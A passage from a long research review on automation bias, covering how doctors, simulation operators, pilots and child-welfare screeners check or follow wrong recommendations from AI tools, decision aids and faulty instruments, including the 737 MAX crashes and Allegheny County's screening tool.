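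The physician who most clearly showed active consideration had also recognised COPD when the AI said there was none. She pointed out that she had reached her view without relying on the AI, went through the scan again from top to bottom, and considered features that might support the AI's verdict. The lungs still looked abnormal to her, so she correctly kept her diagnosis. But even she did not find out why the AI had erred, because nothing in the data explained it.

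Experience affected the kinds of mistakes physicians made more clearly than how often they made them. The 12 experienced radiologists made ten correct diagnoses without the AI and eight with wrong advice, which did not differ significantly from the novices' results. Some novices based their first view on the AI's verdict, but none of the experienced radiologists did, and they re-examined the data more when the advice was wrong. However, they more often ignored the AI even when it was right, and some used the re-examination to find a diagnosis that fitted both their own view and the AI's mistake.

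### Senior clinicians who probe the data

In a more recent study, experienced clinicians examined a tool's data closely. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) tested a system that predicts the risk of death within a year for dialysis patients and the risk of premature birth in multiple pregnancies. The system plots the patient's risk as a curve across visits, lists the measurements that most influenced the prediction, and adds a summary written by a language model. Moving the cursor over a point on the curve shows the measurements from that visit.

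Sixteen clinicians assessed ten cases each, half with the system and half with an ordinary digital record. Usable screen recordings were available for three juniors and nine seniors, who had more than five years' experience. The seniors inspected points on the curve more often than the juniors did (an average of 2.13 times against 0.60) and moved more often between the patient's history and current status (1.69 against 0.40). Zhu and colleagues call this adversarial verification, because the seniors appeared to be testing the system's logic rather than trusting its prediction.

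The interviews suggest that some clinicians looked for specific faults. One chief physician pointed out that the written summary had flagged digestive disease when the recorded value was zero. Unlike the faults in the think-aloud study, this was a real contradiction that anyone could confirm by checking the summary against the record. An obstetrician questioned how the system filled in missing measurements. Its developers had used methods such as carrying forward the last recorded value, which could make an old reading look current.

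The recordings can't show how often such doubts led to a correct rejection. Some of the predictions were wrong, but the researchers did not analyse the seniors' behaviour on those cases separately, so the seniors may have probed every case about equally. Three juniors are also too few to say much about how inexperienced clinicians behave. Among the eight clinicians whose accuracy the researchers could compare, seniors were right in 80% of cases with the system and 56% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

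### Why the studies disagree

The Imperial physicians did not look back at the clinical data more after bad advice than after good, whereas the senior clinicians in Zhu's later study went through the data repeatedly. The timing of the advice probably explains much of the difference. The Imperial physicians had finished their own assessment before the recommendation appeared. Zhu's clinicians saw the prediction and the patient's data together, so some of what looks like checking the AI may have been their first reading of the case. They also had to move the cursor to see the earlier measurements, so even ordinary reading was recorded as an action.

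The same difference in timing complicates an experiment reported in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-six medical students and doctors looked for fluid around the lungs on 24 chest X-rays, with an AI's answer on the same screen. Six of the answers were wrong. When the answer was wrong, participants looked back and forth between it and the X-ray more often and spent longer on the X-ray. The Imperial study did not find this return to the source data. But everyone saw the same answer for each X-ray, so the X-rays with wrong answers may simply have been harder to read, although the researchers adjusted for a rough rating of difficulty.

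Han's participants rejected only 51% of the wrong answers, or 57% when the system also gave hints about where to look. The Imperial physicians rejected far more bad advice while apparently checking less, most likely because the unsafe doses recommended to them were extreme, whereas Han's wrong answers were designed to be plausible. How much people check the data is therefore a poor guide to whether they will catch an error, and they can look at the right data without taking it in.

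Extra looking may not be a search for a fault. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) found that dermatologists made more eye fixations when they disagreed with an AI about a skin lesion, and interpreted this as a sign of greater mental effort. Thinking aloud has a different weakness, which Nagendran and colleagues note: having to put thoughts into words can change how people approach a task. It might also have encouraged Jussupow's physicians to produce reasons for the AI's mistake that they would not otherwise have looked for.

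Clinicians' accounts of what they would do suggest that many would seek other evidence or a colleague's opinion rather than look for the fault. Mahdavi, White and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems*, asked 61 UK consultant cardiologists how they would respond if an AI contradicted their diagnosis of coronary artery disease. The most common answer was to order further investigations. Many said they would consult a colleague or review the patient's wider records. Fewer said they would repeat a test or re-examine the existing information.

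These are stated intentions. Ordering another test is often the best way to protect the patient, but an independent scan can show whether the coronary arteries are narrowed without revealing that the AI analysed another patient's images. If that happened, the other patient's record might also need correcting, and the new scan would give nobody a reason to open it.

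## Why do operators check the right readings and still miss the error?

Clinical studies can show roughly where a doctor looked, but seldom whether the doctor looked at everything needed to expose an error. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology avoided this problem by using a simulation that hides every reading until the participant clicks on it. In their experiments, about four in ten of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it.

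### A spacecraft with hidden gauges

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes the simulation, which represents a spacecraft's life-support system. The system keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set limits. It normally runs by itself, but nine malfunctions can occur in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, such as a blocked valve, a leak or a defective sensor. When one occurs, a red alarm comes on and a clock starts. The operator has to identify the cause, choose the matching repair from a menu, and control the affected part by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. If the repair is wrong, the alarm stays red.

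An automated aid names a cause as soon as the alarm comes on. Operators can check it by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a graph of recent values, and the reading appears for ten seconds. They also have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that pops up about twice a minute, so they can't give the diagnosis their full attention.

For each fault, the researchers worked out which readings an operator needs to confirm or rule out the aid's diagnosis. The simplest faults require two readings, and others require three or four. The hardest require two readings plus two interventions, in which the operator acts on the system and watches how it responds. The software records every click, so the researchers can compare the readings an operator opened with those needed. Someone who opened three of four necessary readings would score 75%.

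In the simulation, the aid's diagnosis is sometimes wrong, but the readings that contradict it are correct, so an operator who checks them properly can always catch the error. The toddler's doctors had a harder task because the record itself was wrong.

### One wrong diagnosis

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports the largest of these experiments, with 88 engineering students. The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and had to pass a 45-minute test on another day. Before the experiment, the researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check every diagnosis before confirming it.

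At the end of the session, the alarm came on and the aid misdiagnosed the fault. If the diagnosis had been right, nitrogen would have been flowing at the standard rate, but any student who clicked on the nitrogen flow meter saw a much lower flow. Neither paper on the experiment names the real fault, but a partly blocked valve could reduce the flow.

The students also had to compare readings with one another, because similar faults can differ only in how two readings relate. For example, a tank that empties faster than its flow meter can account for probably has a leak, even though each reading may look normal by itself. Students who noticed such a contradiction could reject the diagnosis and look for another cause, but those who missed it could confirm the diagnosis, and the aid would then start the wrong repair.

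Eleven of the 88 students followed the wrong diagnosis. The simulation stopped as soon as each student had decided, and the researchers asked the student what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings related to one another.

Six of the 11 students who missed the error had not opened every necessary reading. The other five had, but three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level. A fourth had opened two readings and couldn't recall the critical relation between them. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway. Only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

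### Not looking, not taking in, or discounting

Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that an operator can make a commission error in three ways. The operator may not check all the evidence, may check it without taking it in, or may take it in but discount it in favour of the aid.

Looking at readings without taking them in may have been even more common in another experiment, which Manzey and colleagues report alongside the one with 88 students. Of its 56 engineering students, 14 worked unaided and 42 used one of three versions of the aid. One version only named the cause of a fault, another also listed the steps to take, and the third carried out those steps once the student confirmed the diagnosis.

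The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, which 18 of the 42 students followed. Of the 14 students working without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard. Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every necessary reading, so their click records would have shown no missing checks.

The table compares these two experiments with an earlier one from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). The counts in the table's first row are approximate because the paper gives percentages.

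| Experiment | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Had not opened every necessary reading | Had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 | About 14 | About 3 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 11 of 88 | 6 | 5 |

In the 2012 paper's first experiment, students who would later miss the aid's error and students who would later catch it spent about equally long on each reading while the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down sharply, apparently because they had noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it went through the readings at their usual pace.

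Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something even though they are looking at it. The students had presumably clicked through the same kinds of checks and found the aid right so often that they could keep up the routine without thinking about the values. But the successful students may have been slower because they had noticed the contradiction, so telling operators to spend longer on each reading would not necessarily help.

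The students' answers about the nitrogen flow may have another explanation. They may have registered the low value, accepted the diagnosis anyway, and then reported the flow that the diagnosis led them to expect. Although the researchers asked immediately after the decision, the answers can't fully separate a failure of attention from a failure of memory. The timing data make inattention the more likely explanation, but those data come from different students.

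An experiment on factory inspection by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) suggests the same explanation. Participants looked for defects on circuit boards, either alone or with a robot as a team partner. On five occasions that the researchers compared, people working with the robot found an average of 3.3 defects and people working alone found 4.2. Those working with the robot seemed to search just as thoroughly but pay less attention to what they were looking at.

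Incomplete checking is easier to explain because it increased with the work involved. In the first experiment of the 2012 paper, students carried out 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest. Most of the shortfall on the hardest faults came from students whose aid carried out repairs for them. They usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions that would have distinguished between two possible causes. They also settled on a diagnosis faster, in an average of 21 seconds, compared with about 28 for the other aided groups.

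Over the session, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, while their checking of the essential ones stayed at about 93.5%. Manzey and colleagues regard this as a sensible way to save effort. Counting clicks could make it look like carelessness, and would still miss the students who opened everything but took in too little.

Only one student clearly discounted contradictory readings, whereas several physicians in the think-aloud study of COPD sided with the AI even though they knew it contradicted them. The type of evidence may explain the difference. A flow meter that shows too low a value is much harder to explain away than a lung scan, which needs interpretation. A physician can doubt what the scan shows or find a diagnosis that reconciles it with the AI's verdict.

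The aid was still useful despite these errors. Students without it diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly in the middle part of the session. Students with it diagnosed almost every fault correctly when the aid was right, and 57% (24 of 42) when it was wrong. If those rates held, students would be less accurate with the aid than without it only if it was wrong more than about 21% of the time (79% of faults at full accuracy and 21% at 57% average out at 91%). In practice, people would probably stop trusting an aid that failed so often. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, which they would not be on a spacecraft.

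### What people learn from seeing the aid fail

In the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, then 5 or 20 correct ones, then another wrong one. Two of these 44 students (4.5%) followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine (20.4%) of the 44 who had not seen the aid fail before.

The difference is large, but it would not have been statistically significant if two of those nine students had caught the error. A longer run of good advice did not seem to make people more careless, although the researchers had expected it to. Among students facing their first wrong diagnosis, six of 22 followed it after five correct ones and three of 22 after 20.

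Seeing the aid fail changed students' behaviour for longer than it changed their ratings of the aid. Students who saw it fail at the start of the longer session rated it much less trustworthy, and Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that their trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Throughout that time, they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not seen a failure.

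These students could learn from the aid's first mistake because the simulation revealed it quickly. Anyone who confirmed the wrong diagnosis started a repair that left the alarm red. The toddler's doctors got no such signal, and might never have heard about the overdose without her mother's phone call. Without such feedback, a clinician can follow bad advice many times and still believe the tool has never failed.

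The lesson can also be narrow. In the 2008 experiment, Bahner and colleagues told all the participants that the aid might fail and that they should check it. During training, the aid failed to detect two of ten faults for about half of them, and the experimenter told these participants which faults they had spotted. For the others, the aid worked perfectly.

The experience made people watch the system more closely when no alarm was on. They made about 19 clicks a minute, compared with 14 for those who had only heard the warning. When the aid first missed a fault in the main session, 18% of them failed to act before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 80% of the others. The others seem to have learned the same lesson from that one miss, because only 22% of them failed to act on the next one.

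But missed alarms in training did not make people more careful about diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking them. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of participants followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Most participants in both groups had noticed the aid miss another fault just before, so they had fresh evidence that it could fail.

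Bahner and colleagues summarise an earlier Berlin experiment that found the reverse pattern. Wrong diagnoses in training made people check later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely between alarms. People seem to learn that one part of the aid can fail without concluding that the whole aid is unreliable.

Bahner and colleagues think this is often desirable, since a tool can have a poor alarm and a good diagnostic system. But it would be a mistake if both depended on the same faulty sensor, because a missed alarm would then be a reason to doubt the diagnosis too. These participants did not appear to make that connection. Bahner and colleagues recommend exposing trainees to failures of every important function. These students met the failures while operating the system, so how well such exposure works compared with classroom training is a separate question.

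The share of people who follow a wrong diagnosis varies widely even within this one simulation. Manzey and colleagues give a range of 21% to 75% for two earlier experiments, where the 75% is Bahner's 74%, rounded. Some of the spread is due to small groups, and some may be due to differences in how much people checked. In Bahner's experiment, those who caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. None of these percentages is a good forecast of how often operators in a real control room would follow a wrong diagnosis.

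### Would professional operators do better?

The Berlin participants were engineering students with hours of training, so they were better prepared than most laboratory volunteers, and the task gave them readings that clearly contradicted the aid. But they had known the system for only days, whereas a plant operator may work with one for years. Experience could help the operator recognise an odd reading quickly, or it could make the checks even more habitual. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell how compressing years of use into a few hours affected their results.

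Professionals may do better. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not tested domain experts on tasks that matched their work. Studies of this kind that did find automation bias had much weaker evidence for it than the others. Several of the other studies used online workers, who knew little about the task and had reason to finish quickly. Manzey's students resemble professionals more than those workers do, so the comparison may have little bearing on the students.

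An older review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. The Berlin results are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", because all the students who followed a wrong diagnosis had been warned, and some had already seen the aid fail. But in the experiment with 88 students, having seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis appeared to make the error much rarer.

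Nobody seems to have repeated the Berlin experiments with professional operators since 2020. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) is probably the closest test. Expert operators performed realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room. The study tested the "lumberjack" model, which holds that more automation improves routine work but makes things worse when the automation fails, much as a taller tree falls harder. It did not find that trade-off.

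Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues reply in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment did not properly test what happens when automation fails. Two of them, Onnasch and Manzey, also worked on the Berlin experiments, so they are not disinterested. Their objection still matters here, because an experiment can show that experts cope well with different amounts of automation without showing what they do when a diagnosis is wrong. The Berlin students were also not clearly more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when the aid did more of the work, but many followed it with every version, 43% with the least automated, 50% with the middle one and 36% with the most automated.

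Researchers can run such a test with experienced people. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, followed up three experiments on human performance by testing formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. Researchers could follow up the Berlin work in a similar way by giving operators a wrong diagnosis, recording which displays they consulted, and asking them immediately what those displays had shown. They would need the last step to distinguish operators who had overlooked a reading from those who had seen it and trusted the aid.

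Other research on industrial operators does not answer this question. *Shadow operator* (2023) describes a test at an air separation process, which splits air into gases such as oxygen and nitrogen. An automated controller was set up to make wrong decisions, and two novice operators had to take over. The one who had trained with the controller took over sooner and scored higher. Each condition had only one person, so the difference could reflect skill rather than training, and the paper reports that the other novice was less skilled beforehand.

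*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (2024) found that a decision aid could improve performance and reduce mental workload, but that operators might lose some awareness of the process's state as they came to depend on the aid. That loss would matter most when the aid was wrong. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, note that the AI models being developed to diagnose abnormal states in nuclear plants perform well, but that there has been little discussion of how to present their results to operators. The Berlin experiments suggest that making the supporting readings easier to reach would reduce incomplete checks, but would help much less when an operator opens the right reading and doesn't register what it shows.

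## What do pilots do when instruments or warnings are false?

Airline pilots have far more practice with their equipment than the Berlin students had with theirs, and they learn early to compare one instrument with another. The gauges in the Berlin experiments were accurate, but in some flight simulator studies, researchers made the altimeter or the airspeed indicator read falsely, so pilots had to decide which of several conflicting displays to believe.

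### A fire message with no fire

In the best-known cockpit experiment on automation bias, the pilots received a false alert but their gauges worked correctly. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reported on simulated flights by pilots used to glass cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), virtually all the pilots shut an engine down when the alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, and those indicators showed nothing wrong.

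In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They had not applied this rule in the simulator, even though they knew it. Some also remembered confirming signs that the simulator had never shown, so an investigator who relied on their accounts would have overestimated the evidence for a fire.

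The pilots' own answers make it hard to defend their actions by arguing that a real fire is worse than an unnecessary shutdown. However, a pilot who sees a fire message may weigh the risks differently from one filling in a form.

An experiment with students suggests that doubts about the gauges are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Skitka's *Automation*, 80 undergraduates did simplified flying tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told the aided students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. The aid made six recommendations that the gauges or map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.9 of them. They also missed 2.4 of six events that the aid failed to announce, whereas students without an aid missed 0.2 of the same six. Keeping a moving target centred with a joystick took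 up most of the students' attention, so many may not have looked at the gauges at all. Adding a second crew member in a follow-up experiment made no measurable difference.

Pilots have made similar mistakes in real aircraft. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes a crew who saw an engine ignition light during an approach and assumed, without checking, that the engine had failed. They tried to abandon the landing as if they had only one working engine, lost control and crashed.

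Pilots can also feel some problems through the aircraft's movements, without relying on a display. In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder published a study in which 27 pilots flew simulated approaches with ice building up on the aircraft. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require opposite control movements, so a wrong diagnosis is dangerous. One group had a display that showed where the ice was, another had one that recommended what to do, and a third had neither. Both displays helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, the pilots using them performed worse than those with neither, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted the display. Inaccurate recommendations harmed performance more than inaccurate ice locations, perhaps because pilots can more easily check a location than a bare instruction against what the aircraft is doing.

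### Noticing a false instrument and finding it

Unlike a doctor, who can replace a distrusted dose recommendation with their own, a pilot in cloud who distrusts the altimeter still needs some instrument to fly by, so noticing a fault is only the first step. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes a study in which Stephen Casner's team at NASA measured the steps separately. Sixteen airline pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator in which three kinds of instrument failed in turn.

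Casner's team had switched off the alerts that would normally announce such failures. In two of the three cases, only the pilot's own altimeter or heading indicator was wrong, and correct ones were available elsewhere in the cockpit. In the third, blocked air-pressure sensors made every airspeed display wrong. A copilot working for the researchers followed instructions but did not point out problems.

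| Pilots, out of 16 | False altimeter | False heading indicator | All airspeeds false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Visibly checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| Left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed each failure, but seven of the 16 never diagnosed the false heading indicator. When the altimeter failed, all five pilots who did not visibly check another one strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. So did seven of the 11 who did check, even though the other altimeter was correct. The researchers counted a check only if the pilot mentioned it or turned their head, so they may have missed some quick glances.

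The gap between diagnosing the fault and controlling the aircraft was even wider in the airspeed failure. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the failure and 15 set off the stall warning, so at least 14 did both. A stall occurs when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots normally recover by lowering the nose and then adding thrust as needed. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two stall warnings before they resolved the problem, while the other half had between four and 13. Pilots who knew the airspeed displays were wrong still did not know how fast they were flying, and they could not find out by comparing the displays because all of them had failed together.

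Casner told Inside Science that the pilots were good at noticing problems but poor at troubleshooting, and that pilots do not really learn how to plan an investigation. The test was harder than an ordinary flight, where alerts usually work and a copilot speaks up, but it is still unusually clear evidence that experienced professionals can notice that a reading is faulty and act on it anyway.

### When nothing sounds an alarm

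A pilot who can't identify the fault may still have a safe way out. *Investigation of the Impact of an Undetected Instrument Landing System Failure* (2025) re-creates the fault behind the 1990 crash of Alitalia Flight 404, which killed 46 people on approach to Zurich. A landing receiver shows pilots whether they are on the correct line and slope to the runway, but in the simulation its needles stayed centred while the aircraft drifted away from both.

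Six pilots flew this approach without knowing that the receiver might fail. Five had fewer than 170 hours in aeroplanes, and the sixth was an airline captain with about 7,000. Five of the six abandoned the approach and climbed away (a go-around). The captain did so after coming out of the cloud and seeing that the guidance lights beside the runway contradicted the needles. Most of the others also saw, once below the cloud, that they were badly placed. The remaining pilot corrected the flight path by eye and landed safely. The paper calls this an informed decision in one passage and a sign of limited ability to assess the situation in another.

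Pilots can go around without identifying a fault. This makes a go-around useful in an emergency but weak evidence that the pilot detected an error, because pilots in the same study had also abandoned approaches in poor visibility when the receiver was working. The five who went around also mostly relied on seeing the runway, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether they would have caught the error from the other instruments if the cloud had reached the ground.

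According to the paper, flying by hand helped the pilots notice the discrepancy, but nobody in the experiment used an autopilot for comparison. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) made that comparison with 20 pilots in a moving simulator. This time the instruments were correct, but the pilots received no alert about either of two gradual problems, a failing engine and a build-up of ice.

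Pilots noticed a failing engine after about 20 seconds on average, whether or not the autopilot was on. They noticed the effects of ice after 78 seconds with the autopilot on and 70 seconds when flying by hand, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. With the autopilot on, eight pilots realised something was wrong only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two when flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the ice without realising it, so manual flying can also hide a problem.

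Pilots most often detected the ice by noticing the control column move as the autopilot made corrections. Two of the 13 pilots who kept their hands on the column noticed the problem late, compared with six of the seven who kept their hands off it. The pilots chose where to put their hands, so the more attentive ones may have been more likely to hold the column. But it is plausible that holding the column helped them notice the ice, and doing so takes almost no effort.

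All 20 pilots eventually diagnosed the engine failure, for which there was a gauge. Only six named icing as the likely cause of the other problem, while others suspected a jammed control surface, a fault in the trim system (which holds the nose at a steady angle), or shifted cargo. Some pilots experimented by taking the pressure off the controls and watching what the aircraft did. This could confirm that something was pushing the nose up, but not that the cause was ice.

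Gontar, Homans and colleagues (2018), in *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?*, tested how a warning about a possible fault affects pilots on a simulated approach to Munich. For one group, the needle that points to a radio beacon suddenly swung round as if the aircraft had passed over the beacon, which was still eight nautical miles away. Pilots had to turn 3.8 miles before the beacon, so anyone who believed the needle might turn too early. The other group had a working needle. Each pilot flew the approach once with no warning and once after an air traffic controller said that a cyber-attack might have compromised the aircraft's systems.

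| Pilots who turned too early | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| False needle | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Working needle | 0 of 11 | 3 of 11 |

The warning halved the errors when the needle gave a false reading, but led to three errors when nothing was wrong. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers had designed the false reading to fool about half the pilots, so the percentages can't be applied to real flights. The pattern still makes sense, because the controller named no particular system and would not answer questions. Pilots had reason to distrust everything but no help in working out what was false.

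Trying to make sense of the conflict also drew pilots' attention away from flying. In the 25 seconds after the needle swung, unwarned pilots with the false reading spent about 35% of their looking time on the basic flight instruments, compared with 60% for unwarned pilots with a working needle. Inexperience is unlikely to explain the difference, because the group with the false reading had far more flying hours on average.

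### Thirty-one flights with unreliable airspeed

Pilots in real incidents also sometimes notice a problem without understanding it. Researchers at MIT and Boeing reviewed 31 accidents and serious incidents with unreliable airspeed, and recorded whether each crew detected the problem, understood it, chose a suitable response and carried it out. Most crews detected the problem, but about 30% of those crews did not understand what was happening. In every fatal accident, the crew failed to detect or understand the problem. Failures to choose or carry out a suitable response led to less severe outcomes. Crews who did all four correctly completed their flights within the aircraft's safe range of speeds and angles.

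Eight crews noticed the problem but misunderstood it. The reviewers attributed five of these cases to gaps in knowledge or training, such as not knowing how the autopilot could respond to a false airspeed. One of these five crews relied on altitudes from air traffic control that came from their own aircraft's faulty system. Of the other three crews, two distrusted a working airspeed indicator and one blamed turbulence.

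The reviewers could only infer from a crew's actions whether it understood the fault. For example, they counted trying to recover by switching on the autopilot as a failure to understand, although a frightened crew might do that despite knowing better. The sample also leaves out flights on which the crew handled a false reading so smoothly that nobody classed it as a serious incident. The review is therefore better evidence of where bad outcomes begin than of how often pilots misunderstand a false airspeed reading.

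Contradictory warnings were one source of confusion. In nine of the 31 events, the crew received a stall warning and an overspeed warning at the same time. A pilot who believes the overspeed warning will want to slow down, which is dangerous if the aircraft is about to stall. The stall warning was correct in five of the nine events and the overspeed warning in two. There was too little information to judge the rest.

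The overspeed warning usually uses the measured airspeed, while the stall warning uses a separate sensor, a small vane that measures the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). A pilot who knows this has some reason to take the stall warning seriously when the airspeed looks wrong, although the vane can fail too.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed all 346 people on board, false sensor readings caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly when it should have done nothing. Flight Safety Foundation's *'A Gap'* identifies the flights as Lion Air 610, which left Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines 302, which left Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. MCAS automatically trimmed the nose down if the angle of attack seemed too high, and its original design used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.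 On both flights, the sensor in use read much too high.

The faulty input, a false angle-of-attack reading, set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column. It also distorted the airspeed and altitude on the captain's side, which triggered alerts that the two pilots' readings disagreed. A crew could easily take these for separate problems and deal with the airspeed first while the automatic nose-down commands continued.

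The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. According to Indonesia's accident investigators, that flight's captain compared both pilots' displays with the standby instruments and correctly concluded that the left-hand one was wrong. When the aircraft kept trimming nose-down, the fault's most dangerous effect, the crew switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. They did this without knowing that a sensor was reading 21 degrees too high. But the captain's maintenance entry left out the stall warning and the decision to switch off the trim. Engineers worked on the symptoms in the entry and left the sensor in place.

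The next morning's crew faced the fault without that information, and Boeing's manuals had not explained MCAS. The captain countered the nose-down trim more than 20 times while the first officer searched for the checklist on unreliable airspeed. The captain then handed control to the first officer, who could not hold the nose up.

On the Ethiopian flight, the pilots did switch off the electric trim, so a failure to recognise the trim problem can't fully explain that crash. The aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand and bring the nose back up. The electric trim later came back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Ethiopian and American investigators have disagreed about whether an electrical fault or a bird strike damaged the sensor. Whatever the cause, the crew needed a response that would still work by the time they had identified the trim as the danger.

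Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unintended MCAS commands and counter them in time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined that assumption in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in a statement that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA expected, and pointed to the many alarms they faced at once. In the report, the NTSB assessed the certification process but did not analyse the pilots' actions or rule on what each crew should have done.

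FAA guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear direction on how to account for several simultaneous alerts, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the unwanted nose-down movement but not the false sensor reading that would cause it in practice, so the test pilots did not face the shaking control column or the conflicting airspeeds and altitudes. The medical experiments with planted errors likewise reproduced a bad output without the faulty input.

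## What happened when tools in daily use were fed faulty data?

The hospital and cockpit simulations tested people on errors that researchers had designed. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a child-welfare tool gave wrong scores by accident for more than two years while staff used it to make decisions about real families.

### A risk score with missing records

People who think a child is being neglected can call Allegheny County's hotline. A screener takes the details, looks up the family's records and decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have also received a risk score from a statistical program, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

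*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool worked in its first years. One model estimated how likely the county was to place a child outside the home, and another how likely someone was to report the child again. Both used records of child-welfare history, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health for everyone connected with the call. Each estimate became a score from 1 to 20, with 20 the highest risk. The screener saw one score, the highest that either model gave any child in the family.

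If any child scored 18 or more on the placement model, the tool flagged the call for "mandatory" investigation. A screener could still close the case, but only with a supervisor's approval.

A system error gave the models faulty inputs. The county's records were correct, but some live queries to its databases wrongly returned zeros, so a parent with three earlier reports could appear in the models' inputs as having none. Suppose a child should have scored 18 for placement and 15 for another report, but the zeros lowered these scores to 13 and 12. The screener would have seen a 13 with no flag, and could have closed the case without asking anyone.

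Once the county had corrected the inputs, the scores could be recalculated and compared with the ones screeners had seen. In 2022, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova published a reanalysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, with almost the same title as their earlier paper. It gives the counts below for 10,946 calls between August 2016 and December 2017, and leaves out calls that the county had to investigate by law, such as those alleging sexual abuse.

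| Displayed score | Calls | Flag wrongly missing | Flag wrongly shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too low | 5,836 | 1,682 | 1 |
| Correct | 2,458 | 223 | 7 |
| Too high | 2,652 | 53 | 33 |
| Total | 10,946 | 1,958 | 41 |

Only 22% of the displayed scores were exactly right, though most of the wrong ones were close. Some of the mismatches arose because records change as a case develops, for instance when staff identify a different adult as the perpetrator, and not because of the zeros.

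The missing flags were more serious. Of the 2,849 calls that should have had a flag, 1,958 (69%) did not. A call could show the right score and still lack its flag, because the flag depended only on the placement model, while the displayed score was the higher of the two models' results.

### What screeners did with the wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, across the whole scale, screeners' decisions followed the correct score more closely than the displayed one. Among calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, screeners chose an investigation for almost 60% of those whose score was too low and for about 30% of the others. If they had simply followed the displayed score, they would have treated families with the same score alike, whether or not it was correct.

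The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. Of the families investigated in the same band, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been too low and 15% of the rest.

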